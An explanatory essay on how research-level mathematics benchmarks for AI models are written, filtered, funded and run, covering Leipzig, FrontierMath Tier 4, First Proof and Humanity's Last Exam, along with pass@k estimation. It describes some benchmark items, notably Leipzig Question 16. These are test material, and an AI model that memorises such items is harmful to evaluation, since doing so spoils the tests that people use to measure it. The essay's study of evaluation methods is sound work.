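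Contributors can also keep earning by writing more artificial problems. For example, a contributor could combine three unrelated questions and ask only for the sum of their answers. If a model gets each question right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all three right about 51% of the time, so the chance of failure rises from 20% to about 49% without any new mathematical idea. The Leipzig guidelines told contributors that a question's complexity should not come solely from a computation, but reviewers have to enforce this rule, and it is often hard to say when a long argument becomes an artificial one.

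Raising the reward would bring some contributors back, but it would also make artificial problems more profitable. An evaluator could instead pay part of the fee for any sound problem, whether or not the model solves it. With $2,000 guaranteed and another $5,500 if the model fails, a 20-hour problem with a 10% chance of failure would pay $127.50 an hour. The evaluator would then pay for about ten sound problems to get one that the model can't solve, which would cost $25,500. Under the original scheme it would pay only $7,500, because contributors would get nothing for the other nine problems.

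### Who takes part, and in which fields

Three organisers came up with the plan for Leipzig at a combinatorics meeting in March 2026. They led the invitations, aiming for 35 people at the workshop and then adding 14 from outside it. Recruiting this way quickly finds competent people who trust one another, but the questions will tend to come from the organisers' area of mathematics.

Of the 100 questions, 36 involve algebraic geometry, 22 algebraic combinatorics and 18 matroid theory, which studies an abstract form of independence. Only three involve number theory, three analysis and one probability. A question can count towards several fields. The list of fields has no separate entry for differential equations, the field of the Navier–Stokes problem.

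The answer format probably contributed to this imbalance. Research in combinatorics often ends in a number or a formula, but an analyst is more likely to prove that a solution exists or that some quantity stays below a limit, and a program can't easily grade such proofs. A score of 91 out of 100 on this set is therefore mostly evidence about algebra and combinatorics, since a model that couldn't do any probability theory might lose only one point.

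Scientific American reports that First Proof's organisers sought problems from a wide range of subjects, but each batch has only ten problems, so most fields get one at best. A broader test would need both more money and organisers who know people in more fields.

The conditions of the work also affect who takes part. Tier 4 contributors had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and communicate only through Signal, an encrypted messaging app, because Epoch AI worried that a language model might scan ordinary email and learn the problems from it. Those who came to Berkeley also gave up a weekend, and some travelled from the UK. Many of the Leipzig contributors would have preferred to write about their current research, where their knowledge is most up to date, but they were not allowed to rely on unpublished results.

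### Who declines

Some mathematicians refuse this work on principle. Members of the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) promise not to provide commercial AI companies with "technical labor, mathematical knowledge, consultation, or publicity" (AHM, *Members*). The promise covers unpaid advice as well as paid problem-writing. Members also agree not to publish AI-generated mathematical texts.

The association had 1,008 members on 21 October 2026, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026), and 654 of them had also joined a group that does not use AI in research. The other 354 have made no such promise, so refusing to work for AI companies does not always mean refusing to use their products. Higher fees are unlikely to persuade people who object to the companies paying them.

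The promise is clear when OpenAI directly asks a member to write problems. It is less clear when the request comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that has taken OpenAI's money, or from a university workshop whose questions a data vendor later runs. A member could more easily contribute to a test like First Proof's first batch, which had no funding from AI companies. To recruit these mathematicians, evaluators would need to keep AI companies from funding the test or privately handling its problems.

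Nobody has measured how mathematicians' refusals to take part affect the tests. If those who decline are spread evenly across mathematics, an evaluator can replace them with others in the same fields. But in a small field, a few refusals could leave the evaluator with nobody to write or check good problems.

### Prestige, and the freedom to criticise

AHM argues that the AI industry "has chosen mathematics to advertise the capabilities of their products", whatever the consequences for the subject. On this view, an expert who writes problems for a company helps it advertise, because a high score is more impressive when famous mathematicians wrote the problems.

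Coverage of the Berkeley weekend gives this argument some support. Scientific American reported that the world's leading mathematicians were "stunned" by the technology. Ken Ono, a University of Virginia mathematician who was a leader and judge at the meeting, told the magazine that colleagues had described such models as "approaching mathematical genius". The article disclosed that Ono was also a freelance consultant for Epoch AI. The praise for OpenAI's model therefore came from someone with a financial connection to the organisation that OpenAI had paid to test it.

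That doesn't mean Ono was wrong, and participants in the project still criticised the model. Ono and Yang-Hui He of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences both worried that people would trust o4-mini too much. Yang-Hui He said that it had mastered "proof by intimidation" because it stated everything so confidently. But almost all the problems are private, so other mathematicians cannot check either the praise or the criticism against the model's answers.

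A contributor may also withhold criticism for fear of losing future work, even if the contract allows it. AGMAI's members avoid this problem because they are unpaid. The group still needs legal, IT and communications support, which Hairer says the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides. A group can stay independent more easily when someone other than an AI company pays for this support.

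The main reply to AHM is that serious testing needs experts' time. If all mathematicians refused, developers would choose their own problems and mark their own answers, and the public would have less reason to believe the scores. Lauren Williams of First Proof described the team's testing as a public service, which was why it insisted on publicly available models.

Expert tests also produce results that companies would not want to advertise. When the Leipzig organisers first gave each model one attempt at the 100 questions, xAI's Grok 4.3 solved six and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 13. They published these scores along with the best, 44 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

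This answers the claim that such work is only advertising. The problem of prestige remains, because a developer can mention the tests its model does well on and ignore the others. Mathematicians have more control over which results are reported when they own the problems and can publish every score. They have the least control when a developer pays for the test, runs it privately and announces the result itself.

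### From paying for problems to paying for reading

In October 2026, AI companies also began offering mathematicians money to check AI-written manuscripts for correctness and useful ideas. OpenAI had just released 722 manuscripts from a model it had not made public, according to Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math*. Mathematicians had not written or requested them.

On 15 October, the Simons Foundation (2026), a private funder of mathematics and science, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with the rise of AI. OpenAI pledged $5 million of this. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that the total includes both money and other resources, and that the foundation will award support through a proposal process. The support will pay for workshops, conferences and other activities where researchers assess AI-assisted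 results and develop standards for reviewing them. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give recipients AI tools and computing resources.

Reports differ on Anthropic's share. EconoTimes found that the announcements gave no separate amount for Anthropic or the foundation. In China, 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026) put Anthropic's contribution at $5 million, made up of funds, computing and access to Claude.

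The $5 million in grants may cover other AI-assisted research too, and nobody has offered a fee per paper. Some mathematicians have still described the offer as about $7,000 a paper, a figure from a post by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mathstodon, a social network popular with mathematicians. The post estimated that this would buy about seven days of an expert consultant's time. Dividing $5 million by the 722 manuscripts gives about $6,900 each, but the manuscripts overlap. By mid-October OpenAI listed 719 of them in 372 families of related results, which works out to about $13,400 a family.

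Seven days might be enough for a short proof. First Proof's grading meeting took about a day and a half of referees' time per solution, not counting preparation. Some of OpenAI's proofs are much harder to read. 凤凰网 reports that Justin Solomon of MIT said on a podcast that he could not get past the opening pages of its Navier–Stokes proof. Terence Tao has described mathematics as moving from a scarcity of proofs to an abundance, which people may not be able to check and understand quickly enough.

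The day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others. More than half of the 372 families had no complete Lean proof, so a reader has to check whether their arguments are correct. For the rest, the reader mainly has to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem and explain why the proof works.

theHigherGeometer was unimpressed by the offer, joking that "merely dumping" papers on the world had turned out not to help mathematics much. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presented the money as an answer to the backlash and quoted AHM's complaint that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." AHM had written that sentence on 7 October, eight days before the offer, so it was a reaction to the manuscripts. In the same AHM statement, the association called the release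 of more than 700 files "a demonstration of power".

OpenAI changed its approach for its next release. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October, described the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for three new results, including one in harmonic analysis, by organising groups to understand them. The experts also advised OpenAI on how to release each result.

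Paying mathematicians for reading removes the incentive to write artificial problems, since their income no longer depends on a model failing. Because the Simons Foundation chooses the recipients, OpenAI also does not directly pay people for their verdicts on its own papers. But recipients will still use the companies' models and money to study the companies' results, and may hope for another grant.

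Funding workshops through proposals could also leave the duller manuscripts unread. A mathematician who spends a week establishing that a proof is correct but unimportant saves many colleagues from doing the same work, but has little to present at a conference. Part of the money could pay for ordinary refereeing at a fixed daily rate, whatever the referee finds.

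## Writing problems that a model fails

A final-answer problem must have an answer that a program can check without any judgement and that a model cannot reach by guessing or calculation alone. The model should fail for a mathematical reason. Contributors usually try a draft on current models and drop it if too many succeed, which changes what the final scores mean.

### The rules for a final-answer problem

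The question must have exactly one correct answer. At Leipzig, Stump and colleagues accepted numbers, polynomials and formulas, but not proofs or lists of "necessary" or "sufficient" conditions. Two mathematicians can give different sufficient conditions and both be right, and a program comparing them with the answer key would mark one wrong. *Riemann-Bench* (2026), a set of 25 problems by research mathematicians, has the same requirement and gives no partial credit. Even a question with a numerical answer can be ambiguous if it is carelessly worded. Eight points can be joined into 262,144 trees if the points have labels, but into only 23 if they don't, so a question that leaves out the word "labelled" has two defensible answers.

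The answer must also be hard to guess. The Leipzig test for this was whether a reader allowed several guesses would have a realistic chance of being right without working out any details. Guessing matters more when the model is run repeatedly. If a question has five plausible answers and a model picks one at random each time, it has about a 99% chance of being right at least once in 20 runs.

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to guess, and they make up about a quarter of *Humanity's Last Exam*, by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025). When a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, they encouraged the writer to change the question, for example by adding answer choices.

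A problem must be hard for reasons beyond calculation. Leipzig contributors could use computer algebra systems, programs that manipulate formulas exactly, but not as the core of the solution. Mathematicians already have these programs, so a problem that needs nothing else mostly tests whether a model can run one.

For FrontierMath's Tier 4, Epoch AI also required writers to supply scripts that find the answer from standard knowledge of the field in less than an hour in total on ordinary hardware. This lets the evaluator check the answer and stops writers from making a model fail just by requiring a lot of arithmetic. However, Epoch AI now stops each of a model's Python calls after 30 seconds, so a model with the right method could still fail a problem that takes nearly an hour to compute if it doesn't split the calculation into short pieces.

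The last rule, from Leipzig, bans trick wording and questions that rely on unpublished sources. Failing a trick question shows only that the model misread it, and a human expert would also be stuck without the missing source. Contributors could still ask new questions if the results needed to answer them were public. The organisers suggested long worked examples that would not fit in a research article.

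### How a question got into the Leipzig set

Contributors submitted their questions through an online platform called ScienceBench, in the following steps:

1. The contributor entered a question and its answer. Two of the models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked the question against the guidelines.
2. Five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI each attempted it. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the results with the contributor's answer, which the models had not seen while solving.
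3. If four or five models were right, the contributor could not go on with the question as it stood. If at most three were right, it passed.
4. The contributor wrote out a full solution with references.

Contributors wrote the solution last, which spared them from writing up questions that were too easy. But it also meant that models were sometimes checked against a wrong answer, and in several cases contributors found and corrected the mistake only when they wrote out the solution. Stump and colleagues didn't use the solutions for marking. They required them so that contributors would think their derivations through.

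The models could not search the web or run code during these attempts. In earlier trials with code, they used brute-force calculations, ran out of time and did worse overall. If a model still produced an error or ran out of time after three reruns, the organisers counted that as a wrong answer. A question could therefore pass because a model had not finished, which is weaker evidence of difficulty than an actual wrong answer.

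The threshold of three was lenient, and contributors aimed for problems much harder than it required. In the published results for this stage, the five models gave 88 correct answers out of 500, while the rule would have allowed up to 300.

### One of the hundred questions

Question 16 is to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 20 in a row with exactly 30 inversions and without the patterns 1324 and 2314. An inversion is a pair of numbers in which the larger comes first. A row contains the pattern 1324 if four of its numbers, not necessarily next to each other, appear in the order smallest, third smallest, second smallest, largest. For example, a row in which 2, 7, 5 and 9 appear in that order contains it.

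A smaller version is easy to do by hand. Five arrangements of the numbers 1 to 4 have exactly two inversions: 1342, 1423, 2143, 2314 and 3124. One of them is a forbidden pattern, so the answer is four.

There are about 2.4 quintillion ways to arrange 20 numbers, and a program that checked a billion of them every second would take 77 years. A solver has to work out what form the arrangements that avoid both forbidden patterns take, and then count them by their number of inversions. The answer is hard to guess because it is a whole number, in the hundreds at least, and there is no reason in the question to favor one candidate over another. The problem is not necessarily hard to solve, though, and at least one of the five models got it right during the submission process.

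### First Proof's questions from unfinished papers

The Leipzig contributors wrote questions for a test, whereas Abouzaid and colleagues took the first ten First Proof questions from their own unpublished research. Those ten came from fields including stochastic analysis, symplectic geometry and numerical linear algebra, and each had a proof of about five pages or less.

Eight of the ten problems can be answered with a yes or a no, so they would make poor final-answer problems, because a model could guess correctly half the time without having a proof. One of them asks, roughly, whether every network of points joined by lines contains a fairly large set of points with only weak connections among themselves, where the strength of the connections is determined by comparing two matrices.

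These questions are closer to real research because a mathematician needed each answer to finish something else. Nobody reworked them so that the answer would be a large number. Models could also search the internet and use other outside resources, as a mathematician would.

Still, the First Proof questions test only the last stage of research, proving a statement that is already precise. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that much of the important work in mathematics is deciding what to ask and building a theory in which to answer it. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, depended on William Thurston's new way of thinking about geometric objects and on a process that Richard Hamilton had invented for changing their shape. The five-page limit, which reflected what public AI systems could handle at the time, also meant that many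 of the questions were too minor to publish on their own.

A mathematician can supply only a few such questions a year. The proof must be short and unpublished, and the statement must make sense outside the larger paper. The contributor must never have mentioned the answer in a talk and must be willing to release the proof on the test's schedule. If each of the 49 Leipzig contributors could supply three such questions a year, they would have produced about 17 in the six weeks they took to write 100 questions.

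In their trials of about 20 questions, Abouzaid and colleagues were looking for the boundary between what the models could and could not solve. They gave the models one attempt at each question, without follow-up prompts. They then chose ten that met four conditions:

- The model's search had not turned up an existing answer that the mathematicians didn't know about.
- A one-page statement was enough for the model to restate the question correctly.
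- The contributor agreed to release a proof of the right length at the right time.
- No member of the team contributed more than one question.

None of these conditions requires a model to fail. The team knew the models' results when it chose the questions, so it may have preferred harder ones, but it did not have to reject a good question because a model had solved it.

### The Berkeley weekend of May 2025

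Epoch AI brought mathematicians to Berkeley to finish Tier 4 and explicitly wanted problems that models could not solve. It had first tried to recruit contributors individually. According to *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (Asok, 2025), one participant's account with input from five other mathematicians, many of the people Epoch AI contacted doubted that the offer was genuine or weren't interested in the money. Epoch AI organised the meeting to speed things up.

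The 2025 FrontierMath Symposium took place on 17 and 18 May. Scientific American reported that 30 mathematicians attended, in groups of six. Asok says the organisers grouped them by field: number theory, analysis, algebraic geometry, combinatorics, and topology and geometry. Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* lists one judge for each field. Ken Ono judged number theory, and Ravi Vakil of Stanford, president of the American Mathematical Society, judged algebraic geometry. The usual Tier 4 rules on nondisclosure and Signal applied. Yang-Hui He recalled in the Financial Times' *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?* (2025) that the organisers brought in all the meals and that he needed a security card to go to the toilet.

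Most participants arrived with a draft problem but little idea of what would be hard for a model, and they spent much of the first day trying their drafts on OpenAI's o4-mini. Ono told Scientific American that he gave it a problem that experts would recognise as an open question in number theory, suitable for a PhD. The model spent two minutes on the literature, then wrote that it would try a simpler version first. About ten minutes after he asked, it gave a correct answer and added, "No citation necessary because the mystery number was computed by me!" Early on Sunday, Ono warned the others on Signal that he had not been prepared for a model like this. He called its reasoning "frightening". By the end of the weekend, the group had found ten problems that o4-mini could not solve.

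### How the press version compares with other accounts

The problems were secret but the meeting was not, although Scientific American called it secret and "clandestine". Epoch AI had a public website for the meeting, and Asok recalls that it advertised on social media. He says the nondisclosure agreement covered only information about the problems, so participants were free to describe the weekend, as several did.

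The magazine also described the participants as 30 of the world's most renowned mathematicians. Asok called them "a rather thin cross-section" of mathematicians with some interest in AI, and most of them came from California. Some applicants had to pass an interview and submit a possible problem. The group included distinguished people, but their surprise did not represent the view of the whole profession.

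Accounts of the money differ too. The Financial Times reported that Yang-Hui He received $1,500 after devising a problem that the model failed to solve. Asok describes the $1,500 as a stipend for taking part, with travel and lodging paid separately. Neither mentions the $7,500 reward that Scientific American reported. The stipend and the reward may have been separate payments.

The most important difference between Ono's and Asok's accounts is over what o4-mini had achieved. Ono's story is hard to assess because the problem is not public. Epoch AI required every problem to come with a known answer, so this one was probably not open in the sense that nobody could solve it. Ono said the model's solution was correct, but Asok reports that models sometimes got the right answer by solving a much simpler, related problem, and that a mathematician would fail a student for this. Asok also thought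 that stories of the model's successes had created an echo effect as they passed from group to group.

Scientific American reported that the model took minutes to do work that would take an expert weeks or months. Asok thought such comparisons were exaggerated, since a calculator also beats a professional mathematician at addition. Most participants didn't think they were writing research problems, because researchers often don't know whether a problem has an accessible solution. Many said a model could solve their problems without really understanding them.

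The two accounts are compatible on the main facts. The model solved problems experts had expected it to fail, and the experts were impressed. Asok's account is more useful for writing problems because he describes where the model was weak. It showed no ability to reason geometrically and could not draw a simple knot diagram and work with it. In algebraic geometry, its response could depend on whether a problem was stated in terms of shapes or the equivalent algebra, although specialists move between the two fairly easily. In combinatorics, it applied standard methods well but got stuck on problems that needed several steps and some ingenuity, even with hints.

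Participants were also supposed to write problems that would be hard for future models. If o4-mini's written reasoning seemed close to a solution, they feared that a later model would find it. This worry was sensible, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a later report on three of the most powerful systems of 2025, found that models had solved nine of the 48 private problems at least once. GPT-6 Astra now misses only one of the 41 that remain, so at most one of the ten Berkeley problems among them could still be too hard for it.

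The same report gives details of OpenAI's access that Epoch AI's benchmark page omits. OpenAI had the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of those 20. It therefore did better on the withheld problems, though the numbers are too small to show much more than that OpenAI's access gave the model no obvious advantage.

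### What the failure filter does to scores

Keeping only the questions that certain models fail lowers those models' scores, however good they are. Suppose mathematicians write 1,000 questions and a model solves 900 of them. If the evaluator keeps only the other 100, the model's score on the finished test is zero. A new model that solves the same 900 and 50 more will score 50%, although it would have beaten the first model by only 5 points on the original 1,000 questions.

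Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that the models failed, and only about 13,000 succeeded. Phan and colleagues reported that GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the final set and o1 scored 8.0%. These scores do not show how the models would do on expert questions in general, because the filter had already removed more than four-fifths of the experts' attempts. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors acknowledge in the version published in Nature, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), that the low scores are "partially by design".

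Luck also affects which questions survive. If a model solves a question 80% of the time and a contributor submits five slightly different versions, the chance that the model fails at least one is 67%. That version then enters the test as one the model can't solve, though the model will probably solve it next time. Running each model several times before accepting a question would reduce this problem.

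The filter can also distort comparisons between models. At Leipzig, a question was rejected if at least four of the five models solved it. A model's own attempt could therefore remove a question that it had solved, but never one that it had failed. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that this holds for any panel of models and any threshold, provided that the evaluator scores the same answers it used for filtering.

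Li measured the penalty on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, keeping only tasks that fewer than half of the panel could solve. A model scored about 4 points lower when it was on a panel of eight than when an outside model took its place. With a panel of 96, the loss was only 0.4 points. When Li scored the models on answers to a different version of the prompts, the loss with eight models fell to 1.2 points, so new runs would probably reduce the penalty without removing it. If half the panel came from one family, other models in that family lost about 0.7 points.

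These effects would matter when two models are nearly tied, but not when one scores 44 and the other 15. Filtering with a single model can distort results more. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four sets of language questions using each of 18 models in turn. On one set, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. The models' ranking depended on which one was used as the filter, and models built on the same base as that one did especially badly. Tier 4's reward also depended on a single model, OpenAI's o4-mini, so if this made the set unfair to any developer, it was probably OpenAI.

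Phang and colleagues also found that filtering kept a disproportionate number of examples whose labellers disagreed about the correct answer. The equivalent danger in mathematics is that a contributor submits a wrong answer key. As the model improves, questions with wrong keys make up a larger share of its apparent failures. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and the model never happens to give the same wrong answer. If it solves 80% of the sound questions, about 21% of those it appears to fail will have a wrong key. If it solves 95% of them, the share rises to 51%.

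Even when every answer is correct, results on problems chosen because a model fails them reveal little about how it would do on typical research questions. The contributors at Berkeley looked for problems that o4-mini handled badly, in a format that ruled out most proofs. One participant, a geometer, said it was quite difficult to write an interesting problem under those rules. First Proof, with ten questions, gives a better but still rough estimate of how often a model could prove the next lemma in a mathematician's paper.

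### Why evaluators still filter

Without a filter, a new set of questions may be saturated on the day it appears. In the example of the 1,000 questions, suppose two newer models both solve the easy 900, but one solves 30 of the remaining 100 and the other solves 60. On 100 questions drawn at random from the whole collection, they should score about 93% and 96%. Luck would typically move that 3-point gap by about 3 points, so the test could easily rank the weaker model higher. On the 100 hard questions, they would score about 30% and 60%, and luck would typically move that 30-point gap by only 7 points.

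Filtering also saves experts' time. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had to read about 13,000 submissions instead of everything that contributors had tried. Filtering doesn't always change how models rank, either. Li compared BigCodeBench-Hard, a subset chosen partly by model failures, with the full benchmark and found that no two models had clearly changed places.

The strength of these arguments depends on the purpose of the test. A filtered set is good for comparing new models that had no part in the filtering. It is a poor measure of how much mathematics any model can do, and especially poor evidence that the models used to filter it are weak.

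A lenient filter is a reasonable compromise. Stump and colleagues accepted questions that up to three of the five models could solve, so their set included some that distinguished stronger models from weaker ones. But the best single-run score more than doubled in four months, and they concluded that testing the best models with exercise-style questions based on public research had "reached its limits", though such questions still distinguish between the other models.

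For its Open Problems collection, Epoch AI instead chose problems that people had failed to solve, and an editorial board rejected any that it did not consider at least moderately interesting. A contributor therefore cannot get a problem into the collection by finding a quirk of one model.

Evaluators who filter questions by model failures can make their scores easier to interpret. Li recommends that they name the models on the panel and their families, state the exact filtering rule, and keep each model's result on every question. They should also report the panel's scores separately from those of other models. An evaluator could go further by setting aside a random sample of submissions before filtering and publishing each model's score on that sample too. In the 1,000-question example, the published scores for the filtering model would then be 0% on the hard set and about 90% on the sample.

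## Running the models on the problems

Two organisations can test the same model on the same problems and get very different scores. At least six choices affect the result:

- how many runs the model gets at each problem
- whether it can search the web or run code
- how much text or money it may use
- its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long it works before answering
- what the evaluator does when a run times out or ends in an error
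- who runs the test, since a developer may have software and computing power that outsiders lack

### FrontierMath's fixed protocol

Epoch AI gives every model the same instructions, tools and limits in its standard FrontierMath test. The main limit is 1,000,000 tokens per problem, counting both input and output. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A model that reaches 660,000 tokens must submit an answer in its next message, and one that passes 1,000,000 without submitting scores zero. Models can run Python, but the tool keeps nothing in memory between calls, so they have to redefine anything they reuse. The standard test has no web search.

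A token limit that suits one generation of models can be too low for the next. Until November 2025, Epoch AI limited models to 100,000 tokens per problem on FrontierMath. In its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 scored 25% on Tiers 1 to 3 under that limit and 29% with ten times as many tokens. It had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of the problems, so luck probably contributed to the rise. Epoch AI then raised the limit for every model and reran some of the recent strong ones. The scores of the models it didn't rerun still reflect the lower limit.

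Even a million tokens may be too few. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models on 12 FrontierMath problems with up to ten million tokens. At ten million tokens, the models had solved about 12 percentage points more of the problems on average than at one million, or one or two extra problems each. The two oldest models stopped improving early, while the newer ones generally kept improving, so a low limit can hide progress between generations. The models could also submit many answers in one run and got credit if any of them was correct, which added about 6 percentage points compared with grading only the first answer.

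Epoch AI capped spending on its Erdős benchmark at $300 per problem instead of capping tokens, so a cheaper model can write more. *Riemann-Bench* has no token limit and lets models search the web and run code.

The scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, can matter more than any of these limits. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that divides a problem among several agents, searches the literature and has other agents review the work. Epoch AI tested the system on Tier 4, entering the problems itself without showing them to the developers. The system solved 23 of the 48 private problems, or 48%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it was built on, had scored 19%. But the system had up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit, so the gain came from some mix of better organisation and more computation.

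Reasoning effort had a smaller effect on GPT-5, which scored 25% on Tiers 1 to 3 at medium effort and 27% at high. Evaluators also have to check that the effort setting works. When Epoch AI ran an open-weight OpenAI model through one outside provider, the setting never reached the model, which performed the same at all three levels.

Developers can also report the best result from several settings. OpenAI states that the scores on its GPT-6 Astra launch page are "the maximum at any effort". This favours lucky runs, though with 40 of 41 problems solved, luck can't have added much.

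### The four Leipzig stages

The Leipzig organisers changed the protocol between stages. In this table, a model's score is the number of questions, out of 100, that it solved in at least one run.

| Stage, 2026 | Models | Runs per question | Best score | Unsolved in this stage | Unsolved in all stages so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 13 May | Five current models and their predecessors | 1 | 44 (GPT-5.5) | 41 | 41 |
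| 2, 22 May | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 | 75 (GPT-5.5) | 20 | 16 |
| 3, 2 June | GPT-5.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think | 3 | 88 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 8 | 2 |
| 4, 28 September | Seven newer models, two of them also in a "Pro" mode | 1 | 91 (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro) | 4 | 1 |

The best scores rose partly because of changes in how the models were run. GPT-5.5 had the best score in both of the first two stages, and it went from 44 to 75 mainly because it had 20 chances at each question instead of one. In Stage 3, GPT-5.5 Pro had a longer thinking mode, web search and code. Stage 4 went back to single runs, as in Stage 1, but nearly all the models now had search and code, which the organisers had switched off in May.

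The questions had also been public since June, and papers were appearing with results that many of the questions rely on. All the Stage 4 models were released after the questions, so some may have trained on the questions or these papers, though not on the answers, which remained private. Stump and colleagues therefore treat the four dated results, rather than any single number, as the project's outcome.

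A stronger model run once can miss questions that a weaker model solves in 20 runs. In Stage 2, weaker models had already solved two of the four questions that no model solved in Stage 4.

### What a code interpreter added

Stump and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol in two ways. With web search but no way to run code, it solved 68 of the 100 questions. It often used up its tokens on repeated searches and gave no answer to 16 questions. With a code interpreter, it answered every question and solved 90.

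The second test also raised the reasoning effort from "xhigh" to the maximum, so the 22 extra questions can't all be attributed to the code interpreter. Two more tests, one with code at the lower effort and one without code at the higher, would separate the effects of code and effort. Finishing more questions doesn't explain the whole gain, because the model would have reached only 84 in the first test even if it had correctly answered all 16 questions that it left blank.

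A tool helps only if the model uses it well. In early trials, the Stage 1 models did worse with code, but Stump and colleagues found that the September models were much better at combining code and searches with reasoning.

### Runs that end without an answer

On hard problems, many runs produce no answer to mark. In Stage 2, GPT-5.5 gave no answer in 31% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave none in 58%. Gemini was right in 49% of the runs where it answered, but in only 20% of all its runs.

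In Stage 3, the organisers reran GPT-5.5 Pro on the ChatGPT website when it failed to answer a question, but they did not rerun Gemini Deep Think, which gave no answer in 50 of its 300 runs. GPT-5.5 Pro was right in 79% of runs and Deep Think in 47%. Even if Deep Think had been right in all 50, it would have reached only 64%, so the reruns can't explain the whole gap.

A model that runs out of tokens has failed to solve the problem within the limit. Evaluators can treat a failure of the developer's servers differently, because it has nothing to do with mathematics, but in practice they sometimes count it against the model too. Epoch AI retried Gemini 3 Pro at least ten times when the connection failed, but three of the 48 Tier 4 problems never went through, and it marked them wrong. The model scored 19%, and solving all three would have raised that to 25%.

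Some models are too expensive or unreliable to test in the same way as the others. Stump and colleagues left Grok 4.7 out of Stage 4 because they couldn't limit its usage, and one trial run had consumed more than nine million input tokens. They ran Gemini 3.8 Flash without code because its interpreter kept exceeding Google's limit on tool calls. The model solved 41 questions and gave no answer to another 41.

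### Solved questions and correct runs

GPT-5.5 solved 75 of the 100 Leipzig questions in Stage 2, but it was right in only 1,043 of its 2,000 runs, or 52%. The first figure counts a question as solved even if 19 of the 20 runs failed. The results for each question show how often this mattered:

| Model | Correct runs | Solved questions | Never right | Right in 1 to 19 runs | Right in all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
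| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 75 | 25 | 48 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 40 | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 44 | 56 | 43 | 1 |

Gemini had more correct runs than Claude, but Claude solved more questions at least once. Of the 44 questions Claude solved, it got 19 right in three or fewer of the 20 runs, so it often had a small chance of success where Gemini had none.

For nearly half the questions, whether GPT-5.5 succeeded in a given run depended on luck. On 12 of them, it was right in only one to four runs, so a single run would usually have made it seem unable to solve them. Its total score varies much less between runs, because good luck on some questions cancels out bad luck on others. If the runs are independent, the total for one run would typically vary by about three questions.

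GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of the two FrontierMath Tier 4 runs that Epoch AI reported, but only four of the problems were the same in both runs.

Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain why GPT-5.5 scored 44 in Stage 1 and averaged 52 in Stage 2. The failure filter may be part of the reason, since some of the failures that got questions accepted were probably bad luck and didn't recur. Gemini and Claude also did better on average in Stage 2 than in their first attempts. Differences in settings could have contributed as well.

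### Estimating success within k runs

An evaluator with 20 runs per question can also estimate how often a model would succeed if it had only three, or any other number up to 20. Suppose the model made *n* runs at a problem and *c* of them were correct. The estimated chance that at least one of *k* runs is correct is

1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The bottom of the fraction counts every way to pick *k* of the *n* runs, and the top counts the ways to pick only wrong ones. The fraction is therefore the chance that all *k* are wrong. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced this estimator for tests of computer programs. Its average over all the problems is the model's "pass@k" score.

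If a model got a question right in 3 of 20 runs, its estimated chance of getting it right in one run is 1 − 17/20, or 15%. There are 1,140 ways to pick three of the 20 runs, and 680 of them contain only wrong runs, so the estimated chance of at least one right answer in three runs is 1 − 680/1,140, or about 40%. For ten runs, it is about 89%.

A simpler method would take the observed success rate, 15%, and calculate 1 − 0.85³, which gives 39%. Chen and colleagues showed that this method is biased. Suppose a model is right half the time, so its chance of succeeding at least once in two runs is 75%. Two runs will produce no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. The simpler method gives 0%, 75% and 100% in these cases, which averages 62.5%. The estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which averages 75%.

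According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the estimator requires the runs to be independent attempts at the same problem and *n* to be reasonably large compared with *k*. Twenty runs are plenty for estimating the chance of success within three attempts, but not within 100.

### Which number of runs to report

The right value of *k* depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who plans to ask a model once needs the score for *k* = 1, ideally averaged over many runs.

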